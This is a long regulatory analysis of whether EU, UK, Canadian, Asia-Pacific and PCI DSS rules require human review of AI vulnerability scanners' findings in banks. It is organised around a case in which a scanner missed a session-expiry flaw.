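The Act's rules on safety components do not cover a banking app's security scanner, because they apply only to components of listed products or listed kinds of infrastructure, and a banking app is neither. The binding definition of a safety component could otherwise be read to include the scanner. Since July 2026 it has depended partly on the component's purpose, which must be to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, and partly on whether its failure would endanger them. Money is property, and a scanner that misses the session flaw could help a thief empty an account. However, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the term, for critical infrastructure, as covering physical harm to people and physical damage to property, although they are a draft and predate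 the new definition.

### A scanner, and a tool that also scores people

The scanner from the account-recovery case is not used for any of the listed purposes, so Article 14 does not apply to it, no matter how much a missed flaw could harm customers.

Suppose the bank also buys a tool that monitors logins, gives every customer a risk score, and ranks the bank's developers by how many flaws they introduce. Either the customer scores or the developer rankings could make the tool high-risk.

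Whether the customer score is high-risk depends on its use. Annex III covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness but exempts AI that detects financial fraud. A score used only to block suspicious logins falls outside Annex III, but if the bank's loan officers also use it to judge applicants, the system is high-risk. The law firm William Fry points out that the draft guidelines contain no equivalent fraud exemption for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, so a system with that purpose stays high-risk even if it also helps to detect fraud. To keep the fraud function out of the high-risk category, the insurer would have to show that it is a separate system with its own purpose.

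Ranking developers is easier to classify. Annex III's employment heading includes performance monitoring, according to the summary in INNOQ's *Annex III*. The Act exempts some systems with a listed use from the high-risk category, such as those that only do preparatory work, but Cuatrecasas, another law firm, notes that this exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Scoring individual developers on their work almost certainly counts as profiling.

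A bank can also turn the first tool into the second by using the scanner's findings to set developers' bonuses. This changes the tool's intended purpose, and under Article 25 the bank may become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The original vendor must then supply documentation and known failure modes unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the tool into a high-risk system, so security vendors have an incentive to include that restriction in their terms.

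Even for the second tool, Article 14 would probably do little to improve the security findings, because its purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The person overseeing the ranking would check whether it treats a developer unfairly, and could do that well without checking whether a "no issue" verdict on session expiry was correct.

### The new dates and the literacy duty

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of these rules were due to start. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a use listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to product-related systems. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were late.

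For systems already on the market before those dates, the rules will apply only if the design changes significantly. A bank that starts ranking its developers in November 2027 could therefore continue for years without the Article 14 safeguards. The amendments do not specify whether replacing the language model inside a tool counts as a significant design change. It seems significant if all of the tool's judgements come from the model, but this is an interpretation.

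Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, does cover ordinary code scanners. It has applied since 2 February 2025 to every provider and deployer, whatever the level of risk. It originally required them to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union weakened this duty in July 2026. Firms must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what their staff already know and the context of use, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

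For the account-recovery team, useful training would show the engineer how to check what the tool had not read, and teach the release manager that "nothing high or critical still open" covers only what the tool reported. A half-hour video about chatbots might also satisfy Article 4, which requires training for the reviewers but does not require them to review anything.

### DORA's testing programme

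The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as DORA, has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms, payment firms and most other regulated financial businesses. It makes each firm's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk. Like the AI Act, it is binding in every member state without national legislation.

Article 24 requires every covered firm except the very smallest to run a testing programme. *Chapter IV*, from the law firm Hannes Snellman, reproduces the requirement that tests be "undertaken by independent parties, whether internal or external". This is stricter than the US interagency guidelines, which only recommend independence and accept an independent review of a test run by the firm's own security staff.

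Article 24 does not define independence, but it requires a firm that uses internal testers to give them enough resources and to avoid conflicts of interest in both the design and the execution of the test. The natural reading is that people should not test what they built or run. For an AI tool, designing the test includes choosing what the tool will read, and the error in the account-recovery case began with that choice. If the engineer who made the choice belonged to the app's team, the bank had a conflict of interest before the scan started, and an independent review of the 40 findings could not have removed it.

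The firm must test all systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year. It must also rank and remedy the problems the tests reveal, and have a method for confirming that it has fully dealt with them. A bank that lets the AI tool recheck its own patches has a method, but the recheck is weak evidence that the problems have been fully dealt with.

Article 25 gives examples of suitable tests, including vulnerability scans, source code reviews where feasible, end-to-end tests and penetration tests. A firm need not perform all of them. But central securities depositories (which keep the records of who owns shares and bonds) and central counterparties (which stand between buyers and sellers) must carry out a vulnerability assessment before they deploy or redeploy applications.

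### Threat-led penetration tests

In addition to ordinary tests, Article 26 requires larger or more important firms, selected by supervisors, to undergo a threat-led penetration test, normally at least every three years. A team imitates the methods of real attackers against the firm's live systems, and the test must cover several or all of the firm's critical or important functions.

Article 27 requires testers to be highly suitable and reputable, to have specific expertise in threat intelligence and penetration testing, and to hold accreditation or follow a formal code of conduct. They also need independent assurance that they manage the risks of the test soundly, and professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. Firms may use their own staff if the supervisor approves, but they must use outside testers for every third test. The largest euro-area banks, which the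 European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly, must always use outside testers.

Such a team might well find the session flaw, since it does not start from the scanner's list and keeping a stolen session alive is a standard technique. But it would be lucky if the test came soon after the account-recovery feature was released.

### The duties in Delegated Regulation 2024/1774

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which supplements DORA and is equally binding, sets the detailed rules for everyday security work. Three of its articles apply directly to the steps between a finding and a release.

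Article 10 requires firms to scan for vulnerabilities automatically, at least weekly for systems that support critical or important functions, to record the vulnerabilities they detect, and to check that repairs have worked. When firms decide what to patch first, they must consider the criticality of the vulnerability, their own classification of the affected system and that system's risk profile, according to the copy in Advisera's *Article 10*. A bank that patches only in order of the AI tool's severity ratings would probably fall short, because the second and third factors come from the bank's records, which the tool may not have had. However, Article 10 does not require the bank to record or follow up a "no issue" verdict, because that is not a detected vulnerability.

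Article 16 requires firms to have a procedure for testing and approving systems before use and after maintenance. The procedure must include source code reviews with static testing, which examines code without running it, and dynamic testing, which runs it. Systems exposed to the internet must also undergo security testing. Firms must then identify and analyse weaknesses in the code, adopt an action plan to address them and monitor its progress.

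In the account-recovery case, the dynamic part of the rule would have required a bank to run the feature, either by hand or automatically. The AI tool only read code and documents, so a bank that relied on it alone would have broken the rule. A tester who logged in on two phones and reset the password on one would have seen the other stay logged in. But the rule does not prescribe that test, and a bank could run hundreds of others without trying it.

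Article 17 covers changes, including patches. The functions that approve a change must be independent of those that request and implement it, but the requesting and implementing functions need not be independent of each other. According to a recital reproduced by Europalov, firms should segregate duties to limit conflicts of interest. A firm may approve an urgent patch after applying it, provided it has proper safeguards and documents what it did.

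In the account-recovery case, the tool effectively requested each patch by reporting a flaw, then wrote most of them. A second developer approved the patches. Whether this satisfies Article 17 depends on whether two developers on the same team belong to different "functions". A cautious bank would move the approval to a separate release or change-management team.

### Can an AI tool be the tester or the reviewer?

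This question has no explicit answer in DORA or the delegated regulation. The answer differs by task, and only the first row of the table below follows directly from their text.

| Task | Provision | Can an AI tool do it alone? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular vulnerability scan | Delegated Regulation, Article 10 | Yes | The text requires automated scanning |
| Ordinary resilience test | DORA, Articles 24 and 25 | No; whoever runs the tool is the tester | Interpretation |
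| Threat-led penetration test | DORA, Articles 26 and 27 | No | Strong interpretation, from the requirements on testers |
| Source code review | Delegated Regulation, Article 16 | It can do much of the work, but the firm must adopt the action plan | Interpretation |
| Approval of a change | Delegated Regulation, Article 17 | Not if it wrote the change; otherwise doubtful | Interpretation |

It is easiest to argue against an AI tool serving as a threat-led tester, because software cannot take out indemnity insurance or be held liable for negligence. A qualified team may use AI to find a way into the systems it is testing and still count as the tester.

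For ordinary tests, the answer depends mainly on the word "parties". In legal usage a party is a person or an organisation, and Article 25 lists scanning software among the tests and tools. On this reading, when an app's own developers run a scan, they are the party testing it, no matter who sold them the scanner.

A bank could get around this by paying the vendor to run the scan as a service. The vendor is an organisation that has no part in building the app, and it could decide the scope of the scan itself. It would plausibly count as an independent external party even if none of its employees read the findings, so DORA would not guarantee that a person had looked at the results.

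The source code review leaves even more room for automation. Static and dynamic testing already involve software, and a tool can analyse a weakness well. The firm still has to adopt and monitor the action plan, and in practice a person will do that. But a manager can adopt the plan without asking whether the analysis missed any weaknesses.

Humans are hardest to replace in the task of approval. A bank might propose a second AI tool, from a different vendor, as the independent approver. Article 17 refers to functions, not people, so its wording does not rule this out. The objection is that a function in a bank is a unit with assigned responsibilities, and a tool can't hold a responsibility. If both tools also ran on the same underlying model, they would be independent mostly in name and might share blind spots.

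### What the European supervisors have said

The ECB has come closest to asking for human review of AI security tools. In a June 2026 letter to a member of the European Parliament, the ECB (2026) called the risks of banks' own AI use a key element of its supervisory priorities for 2026 to 2028, which it set in late 2025. It had also been collecting information on how banks use AI.

On 7 July, the ECB followed with a letter to the chief executives of the banks it supervises directly. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Supervisory Board chair Buch (2026) writes that AI-based tools could complement vulnerability scanning where appropriate, but that banks should first thoroughly assess their benefits and risks. Use of the tools should remain subject to "adequate safeguards, human oversight and robust risk management". Later in the letter, Buch sets similar conditions,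 including validation, for AI-assisted defensive tools in general.

The letter is supervisory guidance. It lists these measures as actions for consideration and does not define human oversight, so a bank could reasonably have a person approve each finding or have one monitor the tool. The guidance still has some force because each bank had to send its supervisory team an action plan, with clear roles and responsibilities, by 31 October 2026. Supervisors are likely to question a plan that includes an AI scanner but no reviewer.

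On 31 July the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and securities markets, issued a joint statement, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026). It describes the existing rules as technology-neutral and still a solid foundation. It suggests that AI can strengthen security operations centres, which monitor a firm's systems for attacks, and red teams, which simulate them, "in addition to existing technical and staff capabilities". That phrase supports the view that AI is a tool for testers and not a substitute for them, but only weakly, because the ESAs were discussing how to improve defences and did not consider who counts as an independent tester.

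The statement's annex encourages more automation, including AI-driven threat modelling, continuous scanning, and automated patching of high-risk systems. For automated patching, the ESAs recommend clear criteria for which patches and systems to include, sufficient testing (which may itself be automated), monitoring, and a way to reverse a bad patch. They do not mention a person approving each patch. The annex creates no new requirements, so the independence rule in Article 17 still applies. A bank could probably satisfy both by having an independent function approve the criteria in advance, then letting the system install any patch that meets them without individual review.

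In another of the annex's examples, the ESAs advise firms to keep their source code confidential, because attackers can use capable models to search leaked code for flaws. A bank that applied this advice carelessly might withhold its most sensitive code from an outside AI scanner, including the code that manages customers' login sessions. The scanner would then analyze the rest of the app without that code, which could make its findings worse.

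## What do regulators in the United Kingdom, Canada and Asia-Pacific expect?

Regulators in the United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore have addressed AI in security work mainly through guidance. They urge firms to find and fix flaws faster, with more automation, but also to keep people in control of important decisions. The UK authorities emphasise speed. Canada's banking supervisor includes both AI triage and human oversight in its list of suggestions. Singapore's central bank went into the most detail on human oversight in its draft AI guidelines, but firms there probably have until October 2028 to meet that part of the guidelines.

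### The UK's joint statement

On 15 May 2026 the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a joint statement on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models). They judged that these models already have better cyber capabilities than a skilled practitioner, and work faster and at lower cost. Because attackers could use the models to find many vulnerabilities at once, the authorities want firms to triage and fix more vulnerabilities, faster and more often. Firms should automate this work "where appropriate" and limit the operational risks it brings.

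The statement does not mention a person reviewing findings or approving repairs, although its two qualifications leave room for one. A bank could decide that automation is not appropriate for some steps, and the operational risk of a rushed patch is a good reason to have someone test it first. But such testing protects against a bad repair, and the account-recovery feature went live with a flaw that nobody had tried to repair. If the bank had let the AI tool triage its own 40 findings and installed the patches after automated tests, it would have done roughly what the authorities ask, and nobody would have opened the appendix with the incorrect "no issue" verdict.

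The authorities expect boards and senior managers to understand frontier AI risks well enough to set the firm's direction and oversee its control functions. A director who knew that scanners miss flaws might ask what the tool had not scanned, though few boards discuss a single release in that much detail.

According to a footnote, the statement is not intended to introduce new expectations and only reinforces existing messages. The law firm Baker McKenzie nevertheless reads it as a clear signal of how the FCA will apply binding rules, including the parts of its handbook on governance, systems and controls. On this reading, the rules have not changed, but supervisors will judge a firm's controls against a more serious threat. The UK's senior managers regime, which makes named executives answerable for parts of a firm, also continues to apply.

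The statement also asks firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that can match the speed of AI-driven attacks. Baker McKenzie says it is unclear whether this applies to every firm or only to those that already use frontier AI, and recommends that each firm record why it has or has not adopted such defences. A bank that lets a tool close alerts at night can cite the joint statement, but one that makes an analyst approve each verdict has to explain why the slower method is safer. It will need its own evidence, such as a count of the real attacks that analysts caught after the tool had cleared them.

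UK banks also have to consider SS1/23, the statement on model risk management from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Whether it applies to a bank's code scanner depends on which banks it covers and whether its definition of a model includes tools whose output is mostly text. The American guidance excludes such tools, but a UK bank should not assume that the exclusion applies to it. If the scanner counts as a model, the bank would have to validate it, which could show how often it misses flaws. Validating the scanner is different from reviewing its findings, since a validated scanner can still be wrong about session expiry.

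### What cyber agencies advise

National cyber agencies give the clearest advice that people should check AI-generated security findings. These agencies do not supervise banks, and their voluntary guidance is for organisations of all kinds.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned organisations not to rush into using AI to find vulnerabilities. According to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, the agency recommends starting with systems that outsiders can reach and verifying the results with both AI and human review. The account-recovery feature is one of these systems, since anyone with a phone can try to use it. If "results" includes clean results, a person should also have reviewed the "no issue" verdict, but a busy security team would more naturally take the word to mean only the 39 reported weaknesses.

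The NCSC is cautious because finding flaws does not by itself make an organisation safer, and can make it less safe if nobody can sort and fix them. It points out that more than 40,000 vulnerabilities were added to the public CVE catalogue in 2025, while the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use grew by about 400. Only around 40 of those were zero-days, flaws that attackers exploited before a fix existed. The US list therefore gained about one flaw for every hundred added to the catalogue, so a team that works through its findings in the order they arrive will spend most of its time on flaws that nobody exploits.

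These catalogues are of limited help with a bank's own code because they mostly list flaws in widely used software. A bank can look up whether criminals are exploiting a flaw in its web server, but not whether they are exploiting its account-recovery feature. Someone who understands the feature has to work out how a thief would use the flaw and what the thief would gain.

NCSC New Zealand advises in *Frontier AI* (June 2026) that people who know cybersecurity or the particular systems under examination can guide an AI tool's search for vulnerabilities and validate what it finds. This makes the work faster and more accurate.

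In the account-recovery case, guiding the scan would have helped more than validating its findings. A developer who had worked on the older session service, even one with no security training, could have pointed out beforehand that the tool would not read that service's code. The same developer could have validated all 39 reported weaknesses afterwards without noticing the omission.

NCSC New Zealand's claim about speed is also plausible. A person who knows the system can rule out false positives before they become repair tickets, and can spot when ten findings have one cause. The agency recommends fixing root causes and whole classes of vulnerability instead of patching flaws one at a time. But it says that experienced people "can" do this work, and in its closing list of recommended actions it only tells organisations to invest in skills and training. It does not recommend that a person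 approve each finding.

Some of the agency's other precautions could make a scan less reliable. It suggests giving the AI tool access only to what it needs for its task, ideally in a testing or development environment. This is sensible, because a tool with wide access to live systems could disrupt them or leak data. But test systems often differ from live ones. If sessions in the bank's test environment expire after an hour, a tool working there could reasonably report that session expiry is fine, although live sessions on other devices last 30 days. A reviewer would need to know which environment the tool examined.

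The UK agency also feels pressure to move quickly. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent software updates as AI uncovers hidden flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* reports that the agency's specialists have also helped scan the government's own public code with frontier models.

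### Canada's bulletin

In April 2026 the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's banks and federally regulated insurers, published a bulletin on frontier AI. OSFI "expects" institutions to have governance frameworks that deal adequately with emerging threats and technologies, in line with its existing guidelines. It uses weaker wording for human oversight, which it lists among the measures that institutions "can consider".

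OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advises institutions to maintain "appropriate human oversight for high-impact decisions and ensure robust validation and monitoring". It also suggests using AI for prioritising alerts, triage and automated response, and warns that institutions that do not use AI for defence could fall behind attackers who do. Together, these points suggest a division of labour in which AI does the sorting and a person makes the high-impact decisions.

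The bulletin does not define a high-impact decision, which matters in the account-recovery case. Releasing a feature that controls access to customers' money is surely one, and accepting five known weaknesses might be another. But the tool's "no issue" verdict on session expiry did not look like a decision, because it required no action. A bank could have the release manager approve the one-page summary and count this as human oversight of the high-impact decision. That would plausibly follow OSFI's suggestion, but it would leave the verdict that caused the damage without human oversight.

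The second half of the item may be more useful. Robust validation could include planting flaws in code and counting how many the tool finds. If the bank had planted a few flaws that depended on two services working together, it might have learned that the tool does badly when it can read only one of the services. OSFI does not prescribe this or any other test.

OSFI warns in its bulletin that frequent patching can cause outages, but also suggests that institutions streamline their change management and testing to support frequent updates. A Canadian bank might do this by no longer having a second developer read each patch. An EU bank would find that harder, because EU rules require whoever approves a change to be independent of whoever made it.

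OSFI also suggests that when an institution cannot patch at once, it can use compensating controls, such as access restrictions, to limit the damage an attacker could do. This eases the conflict between speed and review. Suppose the account-recovery feature is live, and a tester finds the session flaw on a Friday evening. The bank could shorten all sessions from 30 days to one hour that night, a small and easily reversed change, and have someone review the proper repair on Monday. Customers would have to log in more often over the weekend.

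### Singapore's new guidelines on AI

Singapore's guidance covers the tools that the American model risk guidance leaves out. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its final *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, according to the entry of the same name in Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. They therefore cover a language model that reads a bank's source code.

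The guidelines set out supervisory expectations, which firms should apply in proportion to their risks. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main ones as clear accountability for oversight, managing AI risks throughout a system's life, and managing third-party AI risks. Firms remain accountable for AI that others develop or run for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank would therefore be accountable to its supervisor for the session flaw even if it had bought the scanner from a reputable vendor.

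The MAS guidelines on AI risk management do not apply yet. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that firms should meet the expectations for oversight and risk management systems (sections 3 and 4) from 7 October 2027. They should meet those for AI life cycle controls and the capabilities a firm needs (sections 5 and 6) by 7 October 2028. MAS also plans to consult firms in 2027 on whether they need more guidance about AI agents.

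Human oversight was one of the life-cycle controls in the draft that MAS published in November 2025, so it probably applies from October 2028. According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*, the draft called for human oversight to include documented interventions and to take account of automation bias and decision fatigue (the decline in people's judgement after many decisions).

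In the account-recovery case, the security engineer would count as intervening when they dismissed a false positive or lowered a severity rating. They did this at least fifteen times, and a record of those interventions would show that they had not simply accepted the tool's output. But the engineer never intervened on session expiry, so the record would contain nothing about it. An empty entry could mean that a reviewer agreed with the tool or that no reviewer had looked. Decision fatigue is a more direct concern, which a bank could address by limiting how many findings one person triages in a day.

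How much oversight a tool needs would depend on its risk. The draft proposed that firms assess this by the tool's impact, its complexity and their reliance on it. The scanner scores high on complexity because it runs on a large language model. Its impact and the bank's reliance on it vary by release, and both are high for account recovery.

The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA), a trade body with about 150 member firms, objected to parts of the draft. It argued that the draft could require full AI governance for low-impact internal tools, such as anomaly detection. It also wanted complexity to count for less, since a simple model can harm clients and a complex internal tool may be harmless. ASIFMA (2026) proposed judging risk mainly by how a firm uses a tool, how much the firm relies on it, and what happens if the tool fails.

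The point about complexity is good, and the American framework for examiners makes a similar one. The complaint about internal tools is weaker for security tools. An internal anomaly detector might only spot unusual spending on office supplies, or it might protect customers' savings by deciding whether a login from a new country comes from a thief. The account-recovery scanner would rank as high-risk on ASIFMA's own test of reliance and consequences. Yet in the same letter, the association asks MAS to treat internal applications as lower-risk, with minimal obligations. A bank that followed that request literally would put the scanner in the lowest tier because customers don't see it.

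The association also asked MAS to confirm that the "independent parties" who review AI systems can be internal teams separate from those running the AI. It recommended a longer or phased timetable, and the final guidelines give firms an extra year for the life-cycle controls.

### Singapore's rules on code review and testing

Until 2027, the more relevant text in Singapore is MAS's *Technology Risk Management Guidelines*, which took effect in January 2021. These are also supervisory guidance, though people often call them rules. Linklaters' *MAS issued updated Technology Risk Management Guidelines* explains that they apply to every institution MAS regulates. They are not intended to be exhaustive or prescriptive.

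Institutions should adopt standards for secure coding, source code review and application security testing, according to a summary on JD Supra. The law firm WongPartnership noted in *MAS Releases Revised Technology Risk Management Guidelines* (2021) that the same standards should apply to agile development, in which a team releases software in small, frequent steps. A bank that releases a new version of its app every week should therefore still review the code.

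Agile development can still narrow what a reviewer sees. If the bank's standard is to review only code that has changed since the last release, the reviewer will read the new account-recovery code but skip the older session service, and may miss a flaw in how the two work together. The reviewer would be more likely to catch it if the standard also covered services the new code depends on.

For vulnerability assessments, the guidelines suggest a combination of tools and techniques, which Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS revises Technology Risk Management Guidelines* describes as "either automated or otherwise". They also recommend penetration tests and red-team exercises. An AI scanner would count as an automated tool, but a bank that used nothing else would probably fall short of the suggested combination.

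MAS's information paper on AI model risk separately describes how banks control generative AI. According to Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence*, their practices include requiring human oversight of generative AI decisions, training users in the tools' limitations, and keeping generative AI to uses that are not directly customer-facing. The scanner formally meets that last condition, although its mistakes can reach customers through the app.

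Like its counterparts, MAS has urged institutions to act quickly. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, MAS told them to redouble their efforts to find and close vulnerabilities and to patch promptly. In July it formed a taskforce with the Association of Banks in Singapore to address the risks frontier models pose to the sector.

### Australia and Hong Kong

In their first public remarks on Mythos, Australian regulators focused on vigilance and did not say who should check an AI tool's findings. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission expected licensed firms to be "on the front foot" in protecting customers. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, said it would continue to assess the implications. Both statements appear in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Mythos Leads Global Bank Regulators to Call For Increased Vigilance*.

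CPS 234, APRA's prudential standard on information security, is binding, unlike the British, Canadian and Singaporean guidance. For the account-recovery release, an Australian bank would need to establish what the standard requires of its security testers, especially how independent they must be, and whether a major system change requires a new test. A strict requirement on either point would do more than general advice about AI to get a second person to look at session expiry.

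In Hong Kong, the Monetary Authority supervises banks and the Securities and Futures Commission supervises brokers, and both issue guidance through circulars. A bank there would need to check whether a circular on generative AI covers internal tools or only the content that customers receive. For example, a duty to review a chatbot's answers before customers see them would not cover a security scanner's findings, even findings about that chatbot.

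### Where speed and review conflict

The guidance that applies to the account-recovery release differs mostly in how directly it involves a person in checking the findings.

| Text | Legal force | What a person should do | Effect on the account-recovery release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK joint statement | Guidance that reinforces existing expectations | Boards and senior managers understand the risks; no mention of reviewing findings | The bank may automate triage and patching where appropriate |
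| UK NCSC guidance | Voluntary advice | Verify the tool's results, alongside AI review | Someone checks the 39 weaknesses and perhaps the "no issue" verdict |
| New Zealand NCSC guidance | Voluntary advice | Experienced staff can guide and validate the scan | Someone who knows the session service could correct the scope |
| OSFI bulletin | Supervisory guidance; a measure that firms "can consider" | Oversee high-impact decisions | The release manager's sign-off would probably be enough |
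| Singapore's AI guidelines | Supervisory guidance, phased in from October 2027 | In the draft, oversee AI in proportion to its risk and document interventions | None before October 2027 |
| Singapore's technology risk guidelines | Supervisory guidance, in effect since 2021 | Set and follow standards for code review and security testing | The bank reviews and tests the code, partly with automated tools |

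The calls for speed are mainly about flaws in systems that are already running. An attacker with a frontier model can exploit those flaws today, so customers stay exposed for every hour a reviewer spends on a patch. Nobody can attack an account-recovery feature that customers can't yet use, so another week of review before release only delays the launch by a week. A bank could therefore follow the UK statement closely for its live systems and still have a person examine the scan's scope and its clean results before each important launch. The bank would still face commercial pressure to launch on time, but it could not attribute that pressure to its regulators.

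## When must a named person approve, and what must the record show?

The clearest duty to have a person approve code before release comes from the payment card industry's security standard, which binds firms by contract. If someone reviews the code by hand, a different person with responsibility for releases must approve it. This requirement does not apply if the firm relies entirely on automated review, although someone must still approve the change itself. None of the main rules prescribes a complete record of how people reviewed an AI tool's findings, so a firm has to work out what to record from several narrower duties.

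### Who must follow the card standard

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, covers organisations that store, process or transmit payment card data, or that could affect its security. These include merchants, payment processors, banks that issue cards, and acquirers, which handle card payments on merchants' behalf. The council writes the standard, but card brands and acquirers decide who must comply, through their contracts. If the standard conflicts with a law, the law applies.

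PCI DSS version 4.0.1 was still current in June 2026, when the PCI Security Standards Council opened a consultation on whether to revise it. One question in the council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) was whether any requirements need attention because of AI. That question is overdue, because the list of requirements dates from March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. Version 4.0.1 neither added nor deleted requirements, according to the council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*.

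The rules on secure development apply to software that a firm writes or commissions for its own use, if the software runs on systems that hold card data or connect to systems that do. If the bank's app shows customers their card numbers, its account-recovery feature would almost certainly be in scope, because it controls who can log in.

### Author, reviewer and approver

Requirement 6.2.3 obliges the bank to review such software for vulnerabilities before release and to make appropriate corrections. If the review is manual, requirement 6.2.3.1 adds two conditions:

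- The reviewer must not be the code's original author, and must know both code-review techniques and secure coding.
- Management must review and approve the change before release.

"Management" can mean anyone the firm has formally made accountable for releases, provided that person neither wrote nor reviewed the code. A manual review therefore takes at least three people. The reviewer can be a colleague from the author's own team, so this arrangement is weaker than independent review.

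In its notes on the requirement, the PCI Security Standards Council describes the manager's approval as confirmation that the review took place, which makes the review harder for a rushed team to skip. The manager does not have to repeat the reviewer's work. The release manager in the account-recovery case had the right role to give this approval, but the one-page summary gave the number of findings from the tool without showing whether anyone had read the new code. The security engineer had tried to reproduce 39 reported weaknesses, which a person can do without reading the surrounding code.

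The same notes contain good but optional advice. Code review is tiring, so reviewers should read small amounts at a time and work on applications they know, and someone should monitor their workload. The council also suggests checking how the application behaves to find flaws in its logic. The session flaw is a logic flaw that lies in how two services interact.

By contrast, developers must have security training every twelve months, including on how to use any tools they have for finding vulnerabilities. This requirement is much more specific than the EU's duty to support AI literacy.

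### Is an AI review manual or automated?

A firm may review its code manually, automatically or both. The requirement does not address language models, but a review by an AI tool alone is better read as automated, even if the tool reads code and explains its reasoning as a manual reviewer does. Requirement 6.2.3.1 refers to "individuals" and to knowledgeable "personnel", terms that do not cover a tool.

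Oddly, this means a bank that keeps a human code reviewer must also have management approve each manual review, but neither condition applies if the bank replaces the reviewer with an AI tool.

The bank would still have to follow the rules on changes. Under requirement 6.5.1, each change to a live system needs a documented reason, a description, an account of its effect on security, approval by authorised parties, testing, and a way to undo it. Requirement 6.5.4 separates roles between test and live systems so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. An authorised person therefore approves the release, whatever kind of review came before it. But after a purely automated review, that person may be the first human to look at the change, and may look only at the paperwork.

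Most banks will probably combine the two kinds of review, and then what each person read matters. The second developer in the account-recovery case was supposed to read the patches, which is a manual review of code. A cautious bank would apply requirement 6.2.3.1 to that step, even if only the tool examined the rest of the feature.

It is less clear who counts as the author of an AI-written patch. The developer who requested the patch can review it if the tool is the author, but a colleague must review it if the developer is. Treating the developer as the author is safer, because a developer who misunderstood the problem when describing it to the tool may miss the same mistake in the patch.

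### Public web pages and penetration tests

Under requirement 6.4.2 of the card standard, firms must now protect public-facing web applications with an automated defence that works continuously, such as a firewall that inspects web traffic. Until 31 March 2025, requirement 6.4.1 let them choose between such a defence and periodic review. Firms that chose review had to have application-security specialists assess each application every year and after significant changes, using manual or automated methods, and re-evaluate it once the flaws were corrected.

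The defence must either block attacks or raise an alert that the firm investigates immediately. This would do little about the session flaw, because a thief already logged in as the customer sends the same kinds of request as the customer, and a web firewall has no obvious basis for blocking them. The older option might have caught the flaw, since a new way to recover an account is arguably a significant change. Banks can still commission such an assessment, but it no longer satisfies this part of the standard.

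Requirement 11.4.6 covers service providers, such as payment processors, that separate their card systems from the rest of their network. Whoever tests that separation must be qualified and organisationally independent, but may be an employee and need not be one of the council's accredited assessors. An AI tool does not seem to qualify, because it has no position in the organisation and so cannot be organisationally independent. A vendor might still stretch the requirement's phrase "qualified internal resource" to include one.

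### The council's principles for AI

The PCI Security Standards Council has also published principles for using AI in payment systems. They are guidance, except for a reminder that AI systems must comply with applicable PCI standards. The card standard leaves the approval question open, but the council advises firms not to use AI systems for management-level approvals because an AI system cannot accept responsibility. On this view, a bank cannot appoint a second AI tool as the authorised party under requirement 6.5.1.

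An AI system may still supply information for an approval decision and act once a person has made it. A person can approve patches for each system separately or for all systems in advance, depending on the risk. The council also accepts that a tool may isolate a system during an attack without waiting for a person's approval.

The council wants a "human-in-the-loop", but uses the term more loosely than the OCC does, to mean that a responsible person oversees the process from end to end. AI may write, test and deploy software, as long as the chain is not fully automatic. A bank could follow this principle without anyone approving each finding before use.

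Firms should also log what their AI systems do and hold one named person responsible, even when a large team is involved. Where possible, the log should include the prompts and the reasoning that led to an output. The council's worst case for AI that summarises security logs is a tool that keeps reporting that everything is fine when some areas need attention. The "no issue" verdict on session expiry is a small example of this failure.

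### AI is a tool, not an assessor

Many firms must have an assessor qualified under the PCI Security Standards Council's programmes check whether they comply with the payment card security standard. The council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) advises these assessors on their own use of AI. It does not change any requirement for banks or merchants.

An assessor may use AI to read policies, source code and logs, draft working papers and suggest wording for the report. AI should not decide whether a firm meets a requirement, interpret complex requirements, carry out on-site inspections or authorise the release of findings. When the PCI Security Standards Council announced the guidelines, it stressed that human assessors remain responsible for all findings and final decisions. The lead assessor and the assessment company can expect to bear the consequences of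 poor AI output.

To validate a tool, the assessment company should test it against known benchmarks, run a pilot before full use, and compare its results with manual assessments. A qualified person who did not develop the tool should validate its accuracy. Someone with relevant skills should also check the tool's working papers. For example, a network engineer would check an AI-drawn network diagram. The engineer has to know what the network contains to check that the diagram is complete. The same kind of check would have revealed the missing session service.

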